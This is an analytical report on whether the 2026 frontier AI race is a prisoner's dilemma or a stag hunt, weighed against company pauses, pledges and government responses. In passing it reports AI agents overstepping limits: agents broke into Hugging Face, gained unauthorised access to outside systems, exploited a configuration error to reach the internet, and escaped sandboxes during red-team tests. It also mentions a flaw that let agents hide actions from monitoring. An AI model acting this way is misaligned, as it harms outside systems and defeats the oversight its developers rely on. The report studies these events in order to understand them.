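If the race is a prisoner's dilemma that nobody can escape, we should expect developers never to give up a meaningful part of their position unilaterally. They may still praise restraint and ask for a law that binds everyone.

If the race is a stag hunt, we should see conditional offers, attempts to let rivals check on one another, and restraint that lapses if nobody follows.

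In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader slows down even while a rival races if developers think the danger is very high. Such pauses should happen without anyone promising to pause, and they should last as long as the danger does.

Another explanation has nothing to do with racing. A company whose AI agents escape from a test environment would repair the fault even if it had no rivals. This explanation predicts short pauses that follow incidents and end when the repair is done.

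A pause is therefore evidence against an inescapable prisoner's dilemma only if the company loses more by pausing than it gains in security, product quality or reputation.

### Willing if the others are

Companies were discussing collective restraint well before 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) noted that there was still no formal agreement to slow down.

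At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange and take it to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

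The remarks at Davos sound like those of players in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could also make them honestly. The two games differ in what a player does once it knows the others have paused, and nobody there had to make that choice. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits the prisoner's dilemma slightly better, because players in a stag hunt who trust each other don't need enforcement, but he may not have trusted the others.

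In February Anthropic revised its safety policy, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Next Web lists this among several turns the company took in about six months. Anthropic also withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown, released the model anyway and filed to sell shares on the stock market.

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt both predict that Anthropic would drop its pledge to pause alone. In a stag hunt, a company would gladly pause alongside its rivals but still has a reason to withdraw a promise to pause alone. The revision fits less well with the idea that Anthropic already considered the danger very high, since it would then have had good reason to keep the pledge.

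### Pauses after break-ins

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, and the stricter security caused "significant costs and delays". OpenAI said in its August post that many workloads for its Astra model would remain on hold until it had moved them to more secure environments. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had never halted research as a whole, and promised to slow or stop any work whose risk it found unacceptable.

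Anthropic's agents had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had resumed most of this training by the start of September.

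OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

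According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October. If rivals had no other source, they learned of the restart three weeks after it happened. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, such a delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

Outsiders also could not judge whether OpenAI had restarted too early. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

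Two other delays look similar. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Meta delayed one of its Muse models for safety and security reasons.

Most of this is consistent with companies simply fixing problems after they occur. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the summer pauses to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It also quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who hoped that next time companies would act before "any absurd loss of control events". The evidence is weaker because, as he implies, companies acted only after such events. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had legal and commercial reasons to fix its containment even if it cared only about winning. Its two training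 pauses lasted 25 days in total, or 7% of a year.

Safety measures that continually use resources may be more informative than the pauses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. When a serious alert arrives, staff are expected to halt the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen something less demanding, although the monitoring also protects OpenAI.

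### The call for pacing, and the answers to it

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

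Amodei also said that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If we take him at his word, new evidence about the danger changed what he wanted, which can happen in the stag hunt and the hazard models.

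His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The lack of a joint slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that the companies didn't want one.

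Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis backed the proposal, and that Altman matched the promise on evaluators. This is the clearest case so far of one company reciprocating another's move, and it is the kind of move Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But a company gives up far less by giving evaluators access than by losing a lead.

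More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Before Amodei's essay, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had all adopted the word "pacing" and joined in signing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen. In an August statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he favoured actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's own delay. This fits the repair account, which predicts that a company will delay a faulty model while seeing no need for a common slowdown.

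#### What governments said

President Trump refused. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States would stay ahead of China. His refusal fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also fit a stag hunt in which he expected China to race or thought the danger was small.

Chinese reactions were hostile too. Alberto says that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. In most of the games in this report, two players who both show restraint end up level, whereas under this proposal China would end up second.

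Both governments have nevertheless taken small steps. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommends that the whole industry adopt steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down, so both are compatible with every account of how the race ends. They could still matter in a stag hunt, where each side needs some reason to expect the other to hold back.

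### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

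Anthropic's six-week delay of a new model is the year's strongest evidence against the view that the AI race is an inescapable prisoner's dilemma. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports that Amodei called the delay a substantial concession because the leading American companies are only months apart and their lead over Chinese companies is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

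Anthropic probably loses less from the pause than it appears to. It continues to sell its current models, and smaller-scale research goes on and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The pause is also partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A rival that stole them would get the model without paying to develop it, so better security is useful to a company that intends to win. The alignment work benefits everyone else more than the security work does, but it also helps Anthropic sell its models, because customers want an AI that does what they ask.

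Amodei also announced an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. How much progress this loses depends on how much the new model would have sped up that research. If it made research 20% faster than the old one, the wait would lose a little over two days of progress. If it doubled the speed, the loss would be a week. The rule therefore slows Anthropic only slightly now, but would slow it much more when AI was speeding up its own development.

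Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether anyone else will slow down. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later, but instead of a matching delay, they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they also wrote that shared standards were needed so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

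NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI will publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity. This is a second voluntary step towards transparency and, like the first, a smaller competitive sacrifice than slowing down.

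The size of the delay also limits how dangerous Anthropic can think the next model is. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes that good choices can make the risks very small. He objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, like the roll of a die, because it depends on how carefully people build AI. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position is closer to that of a race leader who adjusts its pace to progress in safety research than to that of one who expects the next step to be fatal.

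### Other reasons to slow down

Slowing down may also save money. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market commentary in Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used only 27% of it to serve paying customers. The rest went to training, research, free users and other uses. At that rate, six weeks of computing for everything except paid service would cost about $1.5 billion. Postponing one training run would save only part of that, and possibly very little if Anthropic had already committed to paying for the computers.

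The timing is also grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing for the flotation, but chooses to take the essay at face value. A reputation for caution could attract investors, but Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the same pledges unsettled some startup customers. An announcement meant to raise the share price would also have been more useful before the flotation than after it.

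Leading companies may also want rules because rules preserve their lead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the companies were pausing for safety or retreating strategically, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. This objection is strongest against Amodei's request for legislation, since a speed limit would stop others from catching up quickly. But calls for new restrictions were already growing in Washington, and a company trying to avoid strict rules would be unlikely to request a federal law that left states free to go further, as Amodei does.

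Amodei says caution can benefit a developer through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, every race model discussed earlier is wrong to assume that taking less care always helps a developer get ahead.

However, the evidence is Anthropic's own account of its recruiting, which could mislead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. He also objects that by racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to do both. Amodei concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom and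 that a leader speeds up the field.

### The predictions against the conduct

| Conduct in 2026 | Inescapable prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Danger seen as very high | Ordinary repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives say they would slow down if others did | Fits | Fits | Fits | Predicts nothing |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Fits | Fits | Counts against | Predicts nothing |
| Trump refuses to slow down | Fits | Fits if he expects China to race | Counts against | Predicts nothing |
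| Training pauses of 11 days to several weeks, after incidents | Fits if the repairs pay for themselves | Fits | Too short | Fits well |
| OpenAI matches Anthropic's promise on evaluators | Fits only because it is cheap | Fits well | Fits | Predicts nothing |
| Anthropic delays pretraining without an incident | Counts against, unless the private benefits cover the cost | Fits if meant to draw others in | Fits, but short | Fits poorly |

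The stag hunt fits every row, which is partly a weakness. It is compatible with both racing and restraint, depending on how much the players trust each other, so these events were unlikely to contradict it.

Some rows should change our minds more than others. Suppose a pause after a break-in had an 80% chance of happening if the race were an inescapable prisoner's dilemma and a 90% chance if it were a stag hunt. Starting from even odds, seeing the pause would raise the probability of a stag hunt only to 53%. Now suppose a voluntary delay without an incident had a 10% chance in a prisoner's dilemma and a 30% chance in a stag hunt. Seeing that delay would raise the probability of a stag hunt from 50% to 75%. These numbers are guesses, but on almost any guesses the November delay matters more than the summer pauses, although it is only one decision by one company.

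The public record also probably makes AI companies look more restrained than they are, at least until embedded evaluators publish what they find. Companies announce pauses, but they rarely announce that they have shortened a test or secretly sped up a project.

### What would tell the accounts apart

What Anthropic does in January 2027 could help distinguish between these accounts. Amodei has said that the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. A restart on schedule would fit every account. If Anthropic waited longer even though a rival had released a stronger model, that would be good evidence that a leader can hold back alone. If it restarted with the safety work unfinished after a rival had pulled ahead, competitive pressure would be the obvious explanation.

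To tell whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, we need to see what a company does when it knows its rivals have slowed down and faces no penalty for speeding up. No company has yet been in that position. Evaluators working inside several companies at once could create that situation, and could also report whether any company sped up.

The 14-day wait is a useful test because it should put Anthropic at a growing disadvantage. Amodei has suggested that the wait may also get longer. If AI comes to do most of the research and Anthropic still waits, even though no law requires it to and its rivals don't, it will be very hard to defend the claim that competition rules out restraint.

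A law that bound every American developer would test the companies' stated reason for hurrying. If they hurry because they fear one another, they should slow down once the law applies to all of them, and oppose attempts to weaken it. If they lobbied for exemptions, or cited China as a new reason to go just as fast, their requests for common rules would look more like publicity.

Restraint would be most telling if it brought the company no benefit. For example, a developer could withhold a profitable model that had caused no incidents and worked well for customers, because it might endanger people who would never use it.
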